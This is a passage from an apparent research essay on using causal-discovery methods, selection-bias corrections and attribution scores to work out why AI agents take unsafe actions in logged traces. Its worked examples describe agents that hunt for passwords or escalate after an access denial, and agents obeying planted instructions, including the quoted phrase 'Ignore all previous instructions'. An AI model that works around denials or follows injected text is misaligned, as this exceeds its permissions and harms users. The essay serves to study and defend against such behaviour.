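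Precise hidden plans probably don't extend very far ahead. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained small networks to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations as it reasoned. In one task, the model had to determine whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times. The probability of the correct answer stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier tasks, the activations sometimes contained a rough indication of the answer from the start. The study covered reasoning steps within one reply, so it doesn't rule out a vague intention that lasts for a whole episode, such as freeing space by any available means.

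### Reasoning, action and result in one step

A single step can include reasoning, an action and a result. An action always comes before its result, so logging them in separate rows is enough to orient the arrow between them. If they share a row, PCMCI+ can sometimes orient the arrow using earlier steps.

The order of reasoning and decision is harder to establish. The reasoning appears first in the trace, but the model may have decided what to do before writing it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of two small reasoning models. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probe could predict whether the model would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks tested.

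They then shifted the activations towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions when the models reasoned before answering, while a shift in an unrelated direction reversed none. The models often justified the new decision in their reasoning. For example, one model normally declined a request to play a song when its only tool was a volume control, but after the shift it argued that it should set the volume to 100.

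This is good evidence that written reasoning can follow a decision that something else has determined, but weaker evidence that the models normally decide before they reason. The researchers kept shifting the activations while the model wrote its reasoning and its answer, so the reversals could have happened at any point. The probe may also detect features of the request that make the decision easy to predict, such as whether a suitable tool exists.

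*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) describes another way to misread a probe. In the puzzles it studies, Qwen3.5-4B considers several candidates before answering. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 97% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. A readable answer may therefore be only the word the model is about to write. This doesn't explain the early tool-call signal, since no tool call is about to appear at that point. In the paper's tests of Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, however, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate.

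The order in which a model reasons and decides may depend on how the model works. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene. When the model reasoned first, its decision became much easier to read only near the end of the reasoning. When it answered directly, the decision was readable before it had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.997. An analyst who has only the text must assume that the reasoning led to the action. Replay can test that assumption by resampling the reasoning and checking whether the action changes.

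### Parallel calls and retries

An agent can request several tools in one reply, but the log may list the calls one after another. Suppose an agent requests a backup check and the deletion of an archive in the same reply. In the log, the check finds no backup, and then the agent deletes the archive. The agent's mistake was requesting the deletion without waiting for the result of the check, but the log makes it look as if the agent knew there was no backup and recklessly deleted the archive anyway.

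To prevent this error, the log should give each reply an identifier and attach it to every call that the reply requested. The analysis can then let each result influence only later replies. Parallel calls can still affect each other through the environment, for instance if one locks a file that another needs. Start and finish times and a list of the files each call used would help the analyst find such cases.

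Retries can make one decision look like several. Suppose a server deletes a file but responds too slowly, so the agent's software automatically sends the request again and gets the error "file not found". The log then contains two deletion requests and an error, although the agent decided only once and the error occurred because the first attempt had worked. Giving all attempts at the same request a shared identifier, and numbering each attempt, would show that the second was a retry.

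When the agent itself chooses to try again, each attempt is a new decision, but an earlier step may have caused the repeated failures. Liu and colleagues found traces in which a model wrote an incorrect test for a bug, then alternated between patching the code and failing the test. Each failure came directly after a patch, but the faulty test helped cause all of them. Without a plan that asked for a test, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though Liu and colleagues caution that it may have seen the solution in training. If the log records which versions of the code and test produced each result, the analyst can see that the code kept changing while the test stayed the same.

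### Several agents with separate clocks

With several agents, clock errors can reverse the recorded order of events, but even perfect clocks don't show what each agent knew. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example with one agent that tests code and another that decides whether to merge it into a project. The tests pass, and the testing agent reports this. It then finds a failure and sends a second message, but the merging agent approves the code before that message arrives. A log ordered by sending time would show the failure before the merge. An analyst might conclude that the merging agent ignored the failure, when it couldn't have known about it.

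One remedy is a vector clock, which counts events instead of seconds. Each agent keeps a list with one number for every agent, including itself. Each number is how many of that agent's events could have influenced the list's owner so far. An agent adds one to its own number at every event and attaches its list to every message it sends. The recipient compares that list with its own and keeps the larger number for each agent. Suppose sending the first report is the testing agent's fourth event and finding the failure is its fifth. If the merging agent's list has a 4 for the testing agent when it approves the code, the failure did not influence the decision.

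A simpler alternative, the Lamport clock, gives each event a single number. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) explains that these numbers put all events in one order but don't show which were concurrent. An analyst could easily assume from that order that earlier events influenced later ones.

Shared files make the order of steps even harder to interpret. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026) proves that one operation can finish before another starts without passing any information to it, and that two overlapping operations can exchange information. Vector clocks recover only the flow of information, which is more useful than real-time order for finding causes. If agents communicate through files, though, the logging system has to record each write and the reads that follow it like messages. Even then, a vector clock shows only what could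 have influenced an agent, because the agent may have ignored a message it received.

### Methods that allow hidden causes

Many of these problems come down to an unrecorded common cause. The FCI algorithm (fast causal inference) is designed for this situation. It removes lines much as PC does, but marks the remaining connections more cautiously. Gerhardus (2021), in *Characterization of causal ancestral graphs for time series with latent confounders*, explains the marks, which have these meanings:

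| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, directly or through other variables |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other, and they have a hidden common cause |
| A ○→ B | B doesn't cause A, but A may cause B, they may have a hidden common cause, or both |
| A ○–○ B | Any of these relations is possible, in either direction |

*Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (Bang and Didelez, 2025) describes how FCI can use a known order. The order fixes the mark at the later variable as an arrowhead, because the later variable can't cause the earlier one. The mark at the earlier variable stays a circle unless the independences determine it. In the example with hard and easy tasks, an analyst who didn't record difficulty would get denial ○→ escalation. This is correct, but the company couldn't tell from it whether preventing denials would help.

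A third variable can show whether the denial causes the escalation. Suppose the evaluator flips a coin in each episode to decide whether to lock a folder, and locking it raises the chance of an early denial from 0.3 to 0.9 on hard tasks and from 0.1 to 0.3 on easy ones. The averages for hard and easy tasks are still 0.6 and 0.2. Agents escalate in 30% of episodes whether or not the folder is locked, so the lock and the escalation are independent. Among episodes without a denial, however, the escalation rate is 15% with the lock and 27.5% without it, because an agent that avoids a denial despite the lock probably has an easy task. The denial is therefore a collider, with arrows pointing into it from both the lock and the escalation, which means that it didn't cause the escalation. The escalation came later, so it can't have caused the denial either. FCI therefore outputs denial ↔ escalation,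 which means that the two share a hidden cause.

If the lock had affected escalation only through denials, and denials and escalation had no hidden common cause, locking the folder would have raised the escalation rate, but the association between the lock and escalation would have vanished once the analyst held denials fixed. FCI would then have returned denial → escalation. If denials had affected escalation but difficulty had also affected both, the association would have remained with denials held fixed, and FCI would have left the mark at the denial end of the edge open.

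Several versions of FCI work on time series. According to *From Temporal to Contemporaneous Iterative Causal Discovery* (2023), the earliest, tsFCI, excluded effects within the same step. *Causal Structure Learning from Multivariate Time Series in Settings with Unmeasured Confounding* (Malinsky and Spirtes, 2018) presented a method, now known as SVAR-FCI, that allows both same-step effects and hidden processes. Both versions assume that the same arrows recur at every step.

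*High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (Gerhardus and Runge, 2020) found that SVAR-FCI misses many real connections when variables change slowly. The paper's alternative, LPCMCI, starts orienting connections before it has finished ruling out false ones, so that later tests can hold known causes fixed, as PCMCI's tests do. In simulations with strong autocorrelation, LPCMCI recovered over 40 percentage points more of the marks on same-step connections than SVAR-FCI did, and about 10 points more of those on connections between steps.

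They also tried LPCMCI on the daily flow of three rivers in southern Germany. It correctly found that the Iller affects the Danube, which it joins upstream of the measuring station. It drew a double-headed arrow between the Iller and the Isar, which makes sense because the same weather affects both. But under some settings it also drew an arrow from the Isar to the Danube station, although the Isar joins the Danube further downstream. In *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders*, Reiser (2022) found that LPCMCI did much better than a random algorithm but was far from optimal, and did worst on effects between steps.

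There is little reason to expect better results on agent traces. Gerhardus and Runge's main simulations used 500 time points and continuous variables. With discrete variables, such as the yes-or-no columns typical of agent data, LPCMCI did no better than the older methods. LPCMCI also assumes that no effects cancel out and that early stopping or other selection hasn't distorted the data.

The graph also depends on the maximum lag, which is how many steps back the analyst looks. Suppose a file that the agent read at step 1 affects its actions at steps 8 and 9, but the maximum lag is two steps. The file then acts as a hidden common cause of the two actions, even though it is in the trace, and the graph may connect them. A longer maximum lag could remove that connection.

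When the data consist of many short episodes, the version of FCI that Bang and Didelez describe may be a better choice. It can use a table with one row per episode and separate columns for early and late events, so it doesn't need the same arrows to recur at every step. Bang and Didelez prove that its conclusions are correct if the tests make no errors and the order is right. Nobody has proved that the known orientation rules are enough, so it may leave open some marks that the order could have settled.

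Some arrows will stay undecided even with perfect tests. In the 1,000 episodes at the start, FCI would return escalation ○→ later denial, since an unrecorded factor could have caused both. If the denial was the server's response to the escalation attempt, the content of the trace might resolve this. The content is less likely to resolve denial ○→ escalation, because an analyst would have to rely on the agent's own account of why it escalated. If the agent is available, the analyst can rerun it with and without the denial.

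## Do fixed delays exist when the agent can reread everything?

The order of the steps limits which way an arrow can point, but the analyst still has to decide how far back to look for the cause. Lag methods such as PCMCI need a maximum lag in advance, and they assume the same delays hold throughout the record. Constant delays are plausible for a river, where water takes roughly the same time to travel between two stations, but harder to defend for a language-model agent, which can act on any part of its prompt at any step.

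### The whole history as a possible cause

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang et al., 2026) treats everything in an agent's history, from the first input to its own reasoning, as a possible influence on its next action. A password found at step 3 is still in the history at step 40, although a model may use some parts of a long prompt better than others. A step stops being a possible direct cause only when the software drops it or replaces it with a summary, as Codex does when the history gets too long. Even then, the step can affect later actions through the summary or through a file it changed.

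Delays can therefore vary widely even if the agent's behaviour never changes. Suppose a planted instruction stays in the prompt and the agent obeys it with probability 0.1 at each step. The first unauthorised action comes one step later in 10% of episodes, ten steps later in 3.9% and twenty steps later in 1.4%. In 48% of episodes it comes more than seven steps later, so a maximum lag of seven would miss the connection. The true unrolled graph has an arrow from the instruction to every later action taken while the text remains in the prompt.

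A longer maximum lag creates more chances for false arrows and leaves fewer usable rows. With 20 variables and 23 lags, each variable has 460 candidate causes. Even if none of them had an effect, tests with the usual 5% error rate would produce an average of 23 false arrows into each variable. The method also can't use a row unless 23 steps come before it, and many traces are shorter than that.

### Distances in 1,351 traces

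The figure of 23 comes from a benchmark that Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) present in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. They collected 1,351 traces from three existing security tests and labelled the main cause of one behaviour in each. The behaviours are 409 ordinary actions that serve the user's task, 532 unsafe actions and 410 refusals. They divided each trace into components, each of which is an instruction, a message, a retrieved memory, or a tool call with its result. A component is roughly a step, except that the prompt's opening instructions also count.

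Across the six combinations of source and behaviour, average trace length ranges from 7 to 22 components. The average distance from the labelled cause to the behaviour ranges from 2.4 to 3.9 components, and the longest distance is 23. In every combination, at least 90% of the distances are seven or less. For traces like these, a maximum lag of seven would be a reasonable compromise, giving 140 candidate causes per variable instead of the 460 with a maximum lag of 23.

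But short delays aren't necessarily fixed. For ordinary actions, typically caused by the user's request, the distance ranges from 1 to 16. The request stays in the prompt, so the distance mostly depends on how much the agent has done since then rather than on a fixed delay.

The labels may also make influence look more local than it is. Each trace has only one labelled main cause, and a trace of seven components cannot contain a distance of 23. A language model helped write the labels. The validation procedure includes only format checks and a review by another language model, although the paper's list of contributions also mentions human review. Nobody reran the agents to check whether the labelled component mattered.

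Agents now take on much longer tasks than these. The evaluator METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it, and has found that the length of task models can complete about half the time is growing rapidly. Longer traces would give lag methods more rows per episode, but would also allow longer delays between a cause and its effect.

### Two ways to score a component

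Chen and colleagues tested two simple ways of finding the labelled cause. Both use the probability a language model gives to the exact text of the behaviour, without rerunning the agent.

Incremental scoring comes from Qian and colleagues. It reveals the trace one component at a time and gives each component the resulting increase in log-probability:

sᵢ = log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ) − log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

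where y is the behaviour and cᵢ is the i-th component. Leave-one-out scoring starts from everything that came before the behaviour, removes one component, and measures how far the log-probability falls.

For unsafe actions, incremental scoring ranked the labelled cause first in 34% of traces, and leave-one-out scoring did so in 54%. The leave-one-out figure was about 60% on two of the three sources but 33% on the third, Agent3Sigma Canary, which runs agents with real tools and has the longest average distance. For ordinary actions the ranking reversed, with 62% for incremental scoring and 37% for leave-one-out. Splitting the traces by distance explains a good deal of this:

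| Behaviour | Distance to labelled cause | Traces | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action | 1 | 117 | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary action | 2 or more | 292 | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe action | 1 | 189 | 41.3% | 85.2% |
| Unsafe action | 2 or more | 342 | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Refusal | 1 | 205 | 18.0% | 94.6% |
| Refusal | 2 or more | 204 | 12.7% | 44.6% |

The perfect scores in the first row mean little because the only candidates in those 117 traces are typically the system's instructions and the user's request, and the request is the correct answer. Excluding those traces widens the gap on ordinary actions to 47% against 12%.

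The paper omits a useful baseline, a rule that always attributes the behaviour to the component just before it. This rule would be right whenever the distance is 1, as it is in 511 of the 1,349 traces scored (38%). Incremental scoring was right in 37% overall. Leave-one-out scoring was right in 54%, so it clearly identifies some components that the simple rule misses.

Both methods did worse at longer distances. Chen and colleagues suggest that the components in between are plausible competing explanations. This is probably part of the reason, but traces with distant causes may also have more candidates to choose from, and the comparison doesn't control for that.

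The leave-one-out results at longer distances are the benchmark's best evidence that agents act directly on older text. When leave-one-out removes an early component, all the later ones stay in the prompt, including any that passed on its influence. Even so, in about 126 of the 342 unsafe cases with a distance of two or more, removing the labelled cause lowered the probability more than removing any nearer component. A method limited to one step back would have missed these causes.

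### What the comparison says about order

Both methods use order, since they consider only components that came before the behaviour and keep the remaining text in its original sequence. When a component is scored, incremental scoring hides all later text from the model, while leave-one-out scoring includes it. Incremental scoring's worse results on unsafe actions therefore don't come from comparing a method that uses order with one that ignores it.

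Two invented cases show why this matters. In the first, the user's request and the agent's own later note each suffice to prompt an action. Its probability is 1% with neither and 50% with either or both. In the second, a planted instruction tells the agent to send an address to a stranger, and a later tool result supplies the address. The probability is 50% with both and 1% otherwise. Using natural logarithms, the scores are:

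| Component | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Request (either is enough) | 3.9 | 0 |
| Later note (either is enough) | 0 | 0 |
| Planted instruction (both needed) | 0 | 3.9 |
| Later tool result (both needed) | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Incremental scoring credits the first of two redundant causes and the second of two jointly necessary ones. Leave-one-out scoring gives no credit to redundant causes, and the "but for this, no harm" test fails in the same way in cases of preemption. Ordinary actions probably have redundant causes, because an agent halfway through a task has restated the request in its own words and actions. Many unsafe actions may have jointly necessary causes. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fully account for the refusals. An early message may raise the probability of a refusal's wording just by introducing the topic, which would be another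 source of error in incremental scoring.

The same pattern appears in longer chains of influence. For some unsafe actions, the benchmark also labels an attack chain, the steps through which the attacker's influence spread, and an execution chain, the steps through which the agent carried out the action. Leave-one-out scoring ranked 64% to 90% of the execution steps among its top three candidates, depending on the source, but only 21% to 29% of the attack steps. Incremental scoring ranked more of the attack steps in the top three in two of the three sources (47% and 63%, the latter from only 12 traces), but none in the third. Leave-one-out scoring alone is therefore not a reliable way to find out how an attack began.

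Unlike replay, neither score estimates the chance that the agent would eventually take the action. Incremental scoring measures how likely the model would be to write the action immediately, with the rest of the trace missing. In the archive episode, the denial at step 2 can't make the agent type a password it hasn't yet seen, so the denial would probably score low even if it set off the search. The benchmark doesn't show how much order contributes, because it neither shuffles the components nor compares these scores with a method that ignores position.

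### Eight cases behind the incremental method

Qian and colleagues developed incremental scoring to explain actions that don't count as failures. In one case, a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal advises a user to buy a $1,000 chair. Earlier, the user had ignored its advice, bought an expensive laptop and reported earning $800 with it. That report received the highest score in the trace. In another case, a user asks an assistant to read an email that contains a planted instruction to send private address data to an outsider. The method correctly identified the tool result that contained the email.

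A second stage looks for the responsible sentence within a high-scoring component. It adds two measures: how much the action's log-probability falls when the sentence is removed, and how the log-probability given the sentence alone compares with that given the full text. The full-text term cancels, which leaves

log p(y | sentence alone) − log p(y | everything else)

The score compares a model given only one sentence with a model given everything except that sentence. In the email case, the highest-scoring sentence began "Ignore all previous instructions".

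The evidence for the method is thin. The study used only eight traces, all built for it, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both generated and scored them. Five people marked the responsible sentences, and the method's top choice was among those that all five had marked 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for removing one sentence at a time. These percentages correspond to 15 and 13 out of 16, and they measure only the second stage. The first stage had no numerical test until Chen and colleagues applied it to their benchmark. In traces from AgentDojo, which is built around planted instructions like the one in the email, it ranked the labelled cause of unsafe actions first only 35% of the time.

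### Varying delays between drivers

No study appears to have tested how well PCMCI and related methods handle varying delays in language-model agents. The nearest evidence comes from traffic. *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour* (Howard and Kunze, 2023) tested ten methods, including PCMCI, DYNOTEARS and VAR-LiNGAM. Each scene had two cars driving in convoy and a third driving independently, so the correct graph had one link, between the convoy cars.

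The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of proposed links that are right with the share of true links found, on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulated scenes, where the second car always reacted after exactly half a second, the best methods scored close to 1. On recordings of real drivers, the best score was about 0.565. Setting the maximum lag too high generally worsened the results.

According to Howard and Kunze, the likely reasons are that real reaction times vary and interactions are rare. The simulated scenes contained 12 interactions in 50 to 70 seconds, while a real scene usually lasted 30 seconds or less and had a few at most. Agent traces are likely to have both problems. But the real recordings were also noisier, so the study doesn't show how much the varying delays contributed. Varying only the reaction time in the simulated scenes would have isolated that effect.

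Howard and Kunze's next paper, *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (2023), drops lags. They first convert each car's movements into events, such as a decision to slow to a new speed. They then simulate what would have happened with both cars' decisions, with only one of them, and with neither. Suppose the front car brakes and the rear car brakes after it. They conclude that the first decision caused the second if the rear car would have crashed by not braking, but would have been safe had neither car braked. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether the rear driver took half a second or two seconds to respond.

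On 3,396 highway scenes, this collision test scored 0.649, and the best lag method, DYNOTEARS, scored about 0.45. *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions* (Howard, 2025) repeated the comparison on a stricter set of 115 scenes with more cars. The collision test scored 0.84 there, DYNOTEARS scored 0.20, and random guessing scored 0.11.

The gap is that large partly because of how Howard chose the scenes. The rear car in each convoy had to be less than ten metres behind the front one at some point, and the independent cars stayed in other lanes. Under those conditions, a test based on which car would have hit which will nearly always pick the convoy, whatever the drivers were reacting to. The new method also uses events instead of lags and adds knowledge about driving that the statistical methods don't have. So the comparison shows that a good simulator can make up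 for sparse data, but not that dividing the record into events helps by itself.

Howard also concedes that the links found this way aren't strictly causal. The simulation sets the second driver's decision directly, so it shows when braking would have been a good idea, not that the first car's braking led the driver to brake. A later version lets a simulated driver plan a response and performs about as well overall. Language-model agents have an advantage here because replay can give the same decision to the agent itself instead of to an assumed driver.

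### Pooling episodes and recording what is in the prompt

Pooling many short traces solves the shortage of data, as long as the traces are longer than the maximum lag. For example, a thousand traces of 22 components, with a maximum lag of seven, provide 15,000 usable rows. But pooling doesn't solve the problem of the planted instruction that stays in the prompt. With enough episodes, a lag method would produce seven arrows from the instruction to the unauthorised action, one for each lag, and none at lag eight, even though the influence continues.

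A better reply is to add a variable that becomes 1 when the planted instruction enters the prompt and returns to 0 if the software removes it. In the example, the agent obeys with probability 0.1 whenever this variable is 1 and never otherwise, so one arrow of constant strength replaces all the others. Twenty event variables plus a memory variable like this for each would give 40 candidate causes at a lag of one, instead of 460. With these variables, the delay has a fixed length because the agent always responds to its current prompt. The long and variable delays arise because the original columns record when something happened but not whether the agent can still see it.

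Most memory variables switch on early and stay on, which makes their effects hard to separate. If a denial and a planted instruction both arrive by step 3, their columns are identical for the rest of the episode, and only episodes that contain one without the other can separate their effects. A memory variable also shows only that the text was available, not that the agent used it. Summaries add another difficulty because they can keep part of the information and lose the rest. A summary might keep the fact that a deletion failed but drop the reason, so the log has to include the summary itself, and someone has to code what it kept.

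Some agents make this easier by storing notes outside the prompt and looking them up. In another case from Qian and colleagues, an agent that manages deliveries learns of a rainstorm, retrieves its notes, changes the risk level to high and moves a parcel from the front door to the garage. The retrieval step had the most influence on that decision. When a lookup is a separate step, the log records when it happened, and the delay between the lookup and the action is likely to be short.

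### When the graph itself changes

Lag methods also assume that the same arrows hold throughout, and memory variables only partly address this. Early in an episode, an agent may react to a denial by asking for help, but once it has a password, it may look for a workaround instead. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) treats such a system as moving between states, each with its own simpler model. According to the paper, the data may not contain every state, and an algorithm can't necessarily tell all of them apart.

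Zan, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series*, propose a method that finds the states, which they call regimes, from the data. It starts by assigning time points to regimes at random and then alternates between two steps:

1. It learns a causal graph for each regime from the points currently assigned to it.
2. It moves each point to the regime whose graph best predicts the values at that point.

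The method predicts each variable from its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Once these are known, the rest of the graph provides no further information about the variable. Using all of them also makes the method less sensitive to a wrongly drawn arrow than using the causes alone.

In simulations with six variables, 600 time points and two regimes, the method put 1.3% of the points in the wrong regime. Its graphs had an average F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.29 for random graphs. It also located an anomaly in 2,100 minutes of data from a computer monitoring system. Its graph of the system's normal operation scored 0.53 against an expert's graph.

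Agent traces would be much harder to analyze this way. The analyst has to specify the number of regimes in advance, and each regime needs at least (2L + 1) × d time points, where L is the maximum lag and d is the number of variables. With 20 variables, that is 60 points for a lag of one and 300 for a lag of seven. The points needn't be consecutive, so pooled episodes might supply them. However, Zan and colleagues note that points near a change of regime are difficult to assign, and most points in a short episode would be near one. The paper's experiments also covered only linear effects.

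An agent's trace often shows when the regime changes, for example when the agent receives a password, loses part of its history or is given a new task, so the analyst doesn't need to discover the regimes. Methods such as J-PCMCI+ accept these known contexts as input. The simplest option is to divide the steps by hand, as Dhami and Kersting did with their video game character.

But dividing the steps can hide the most important cause. Suppose an analyst splits the archive episodes into steps before and after the agent found the password. Before that point, the agent can't delete the archive, whatever else happens. Afterwards, it already has the password, so another search makes no difference. Neither graph would contain an arrow from the search to the deletion, even though the search made the deletion possible. The graph therefore has to include the variable that marks the change of regime,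 with arrows into it from the steps that caused the change.

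## How the choice of episodes distorts the graph

A causal graph also depends on which episodes an analyst collects and how long each one runs. Both can create selection bias, a false association that comes from how episodes, or parts of them, enter the data. Keeping the order of steps corrects the errors from episodes ending early, but not those from collecting only failures. Lining up the steps badly adds new errors.

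### Collections of failures

Suppose that a planted instruction and an over-broad permission each occur in 20% of episodes, independently, and that an episode ends in an unsafe action if it contains either. In 1,000 episodes, the average counts are:

| | Permission | No permission |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 40 | 160 |
| No instruction | 160 | 640 |

The permission appears in 20% of episodes with the instruction and 20% of those without it. The only safe episodes are the 640 with neither. If an analyst collects only unsafe episodes, 360 remain, and the permission appears in all of those without the instruction but only 20% of those with it. This association arises because the unsafe outcome is a collider, and collecting only unsafe episodes holds it fixed.

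Knowing the order of events doesn't correct this distortion. Suppose the instruction always arrives at step 2 and the agent receives the permission at step 5. With only these two columns, a static method would leave the line between them undirected. The sequence rules out an arrow from the permission to the instruction, so a temporal method that ignores selection would conclude that planted instructions prevent over-broad permissions. Planting the instruction at random would not help either, because it would produce the same counts. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) shows that existing discovery methods for experimental data also give false results under selection.

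However, order can help detect the problem if the data include a third variable. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* that selection can leave a different pattern from a direct effect. Suppose half the episodes involve a request for administrator work at step 4, which raises the chance of an over-broad permission from 5% to 35%. If the instruction also affected the permission, the permission would be a collider, and the instruction and the request would be independent. But among the unsafe episodes, the instruction appears in 42% of those with the request and 83% of those without it, and this difference disappears when the analyst holds the permission fixed. Neither a direct effect nor a hidden common cause of the instruction and the permission would produce that pattern. The permission came last, so it can't have caused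 the other two, which leaves selection as the explanation.

The proof assumes unlimited data and excludes several arrangements of arrows. Zheng, Tang and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated data and music, which are very different from agent traces.

FCI can also allow for selection. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, first published in 1995, shows that FCI's output remains correct if read more cautiously, but it usually gives less information about causes. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) proves that once selection is possible, independence tests on three variables can't establish that one causes another, though a pattern of four variables can. In the earlier PC example, injected text and a reminder both affected workarounds, which led to unsafe actions. That four-variable pattern would still be good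 evidence that workarounds cause unsafe actions, but it can't appear in a collection of failures, where the column for unsafe actions never varies.

### Agent datasets with and without safe episodes

Benchmarks for locating errors often contain only failures, as Who&When does. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) adds 486 failed traces, which average 29.3 steps in one domain and 119.7 in the other. *StepFinder* (2026) also trains its method on 4,168 failures and uses a language model to write new failed versions of the same tasks.

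These collections are suited to finding the bad step in a trace already known to have failed. They are less suitable for learning why agents fail in general. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), for example, analyses 170 unsafe episodes and names weak reasoning about authority as the main cause in 48 of them. Without safe episodes for comparison, nobody can tell whether such reasoning is more common when agents act unsafely.

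*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) makes the opposite selection, training only on successful traces and flagging departures from them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) objects that such a method learns only what success looks like, and that its reference traces can become outdated. In the example above, the safe episodes contain neither the instruction nor the permission. A detector trained on them could flag both as unusual, but it couldn't learn how much either raises the risk.

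Some collections do contain both outcomes. Chen and colleagues' benchmark includes refusals and ordinary actions, and *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes generated safe and unsafe versions of the same scenarios. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) provides a much larger set, from a simple test of whether agents would keep waiting for a reward.

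| Collection | Failed or unsafe | Successful or safe |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 0 |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | 486 | 0 |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* failure analysis | 170 | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues | 532 | 819 |
| *ATBench* | 497 | 503 |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | 14,025 | 70,500 |

Using equal numbers of safe and unsafe episodes doesn't remove the bias. If the analyst kept all 360 unsafe episodes from the example and a random 360 of the 640 safe ones, the permission would appear in 31% of episodes without the instruction and 20% of those with it. Counting each safe episode about 1.8 times (640/360) would bring the 31% back to the correct 20%. To do this, the analyst must know how often safe episodes occurred before selection, and can't learn that from a benchmark whose designers chose the proportions.

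### Episodes that end early

Suppose that each episode has up to ten steps, and that each step has a 10% chance of an unsafe action, which ends the episode. Every agent still running does a self-check just before step 5, and the check has no effect. About 34% of episodes end before the check, all of them unsafely. The others have six steps left, so 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% of them end unsafely. A static table would therefore show unsafe endings in 47% of episodes with a check and 100% of those without one, so the check would wrongly appear to prevent many unsafe endings.

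Here there are no episodes that reached step 5 without a check, so no fair comparison is possible. Suppose instead that half the agents still running perform the check, chosen at random. In 1,000 episodes:

| | Episodes | Unsafe endings |
|---|---|---|
| Ended before step 5, no check | 344 | 344 (100%) |
| Reached step 5, check | 328 | 154 (47%) |
| Reached step 5, no check | 328 | 154 (47%) |

The static table combines the first and third rows, so it compares 47% with 74%. Comparing only the episodes still running at step 5 gives the correct result, 47% in both groups. This comparison requires the order of steps, because it shows which episodes could still have had a check.

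Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. *Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology* (2008) traces it to studies of heart transplants in the 1970s. Only patients who survived the wait for a heart counted as transplant patients, so their waiting time was "immortal".

*Randomized Trials Built on Sand* examines a Canadian study of inhaled steroids for lung disease that had the same flaw. The study followed 22,620 patients after they left hospital and counted them as users if they filled a prescription within 90 days. Users appeared to have a 29% lower death rate. But a patient who died in the first week had little time to fill a prescription, so most such deaths would have been counted among non-users. According to Catalog of Bias, a reanalysis that treated the time before the first prescription as untreated raised the rate ratio in such work from 0.66 to 0.79, so much of the apparent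 benefit disappeared.

*Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) explains the error with an unrolled graph. Survival to a certain point is a common cause of receiving the treatment and of surviving afterwards. In the agent example, reaching step 5 is a common cause of having a check and of avoiding an unsafe ending, but a static table has no column for reaching that step.

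### Landmark analysis

Comparing only the episodes still running at step 5 is a landmark analysis. The analyst chooses a step, drops every episode that ended before it, groups the rest by what had happened by then, and compares what happened afterwards. The result is easy to read, but the choice of step is partly arbitrary. The method also discards early failures, which make up more than half of all unsafe endings in the example.

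A landmark analysis can also make a real effect look smaller. An episode with no check by step 5 may have one at step 7, which makes the two groups more alike. *Understanding Landmarking and Its Relation with Time-Dependent Cox Regression* (Putter and van Houwelingen, 2016) simulated patients who could start responding to a treatment at any time. The estimated effect was about half its true size on a logarithmic scale when many patients responded soon after the landmark, and about 80% when responses were rarer. This problem doesn't arise if the true effect is zero.

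Dropping early failures can also make the real effect of an earlier event look smaller. Suppose a policy reminder at the start halves the risk of failure at every step, from 20% to 10% on hard tasks and from 2% to 1% on easy ones, and half the tasks are hard. By step 5, hard tasks make up 41% of the remaining episodes with the reminder but 31% of those without it, because the reminder has kept more hard tasks from failing. The risk at step 5 is then 4.7% with the reminder and 7.5% without, so the reminder appears to reduce the risk by 38% instead of 50%. Recording difficulty and comparing tasks of the same difficulty would solve this, as would starting the comparison when the reminder appears.

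A method from drug research keeps the early failures. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, recommend designing the analysis as if it were a randomised trial. If two policies look the same at the start, such as "check before step 5" and "never check", the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Copy every episode and assign one copy to each policy.
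2. Stop following a copy when the agent departs from the assigned policy.
3. Give the remaining copies more weight, to stand in for the ones removed.

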